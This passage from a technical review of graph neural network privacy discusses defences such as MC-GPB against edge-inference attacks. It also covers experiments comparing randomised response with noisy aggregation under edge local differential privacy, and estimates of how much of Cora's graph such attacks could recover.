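Zhou and colleagues' defence, MC-GPB, keeps the true graph but changes how the GNN learns from it. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, training penalises each layer whose embeddings depend strongly on the adjacency matrix and, separately, on the previous layer. The operator also randomly drops edges during training so that the model can't rely on any particular one. The extended version, MC-GPB+, puts extra weight on hiding edges between people of different classes.

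The operator has to balance these penalties against accuracy. A weak penalty leaves the edges recoverable, but a strong one can remove information that the model needs to predict labels. Zhou and colleagues report that the penalties lowered the AUCs of both similarity attacks and their own optimisation attack, with only a small loss of accuracy. Guo and colleagues also tested the method and found that it damaged the embeddings more than GRASP did at a similar level of protection.

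The penalties measure how much the embeddings depend on the graph overall, so they can be small even if one unusual edge, such as the only contact between two otherwise separate groups, has a large effect. Influence attacks, unlike similarity attacks, test whether changing one person's features affects other people's outputs. Such a change can still affect the outputs of that person's contacts as long as the model uses the true edges for its predictions.

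Both PGR and MC-GPB require the operator to hold the true graph, so neither protects against that operator or against someone who steals the log.

### Attacks on locally trained models

There is little direct evidence about models trained under edge LDP. In the closest experiment, Wu, Fang and colleagues compared randomised response with noisy aggregation. They randomised every entry of the adjacency matrix, trained two-layer GCNs on the result and attacked the embeddings. When the similarity attack was equally successful against both methods, noisy aggregation gave more accurate models on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. They did not test an influence attack, which would be a harder test for either method.

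In these experiments, as in those of Fu and colleagues and of Wu, Long and colleagues, someone who held the complete graph added the noise. For plain randomised response with one report per pair, this does not change what an attack on the model can recover. It does matter for methods that depend on how phones split their budgets or how a server combines two reports. None of the three studies attacked Blink, HoGS or degree-preserving randomised response.

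The graphs that these methods produce still allow some predictions about what attacks would recover. Degree-preserving randomised response at ε = 1 would leave only about 39 real entries among the 10,800 in Cora's noisy lists, so even an attack that recovered every entry would reveal little about who is connected to whom. With the hard version of Blink at ε = 5 per person, the repaired graph on which the server trains the GNN has a topology leakage of about 90% on Cora. If influence attacks extract this graph as completely as they extracted EdgeRand's, a customer who can only query the model would recover nearly all of Cora's edges.
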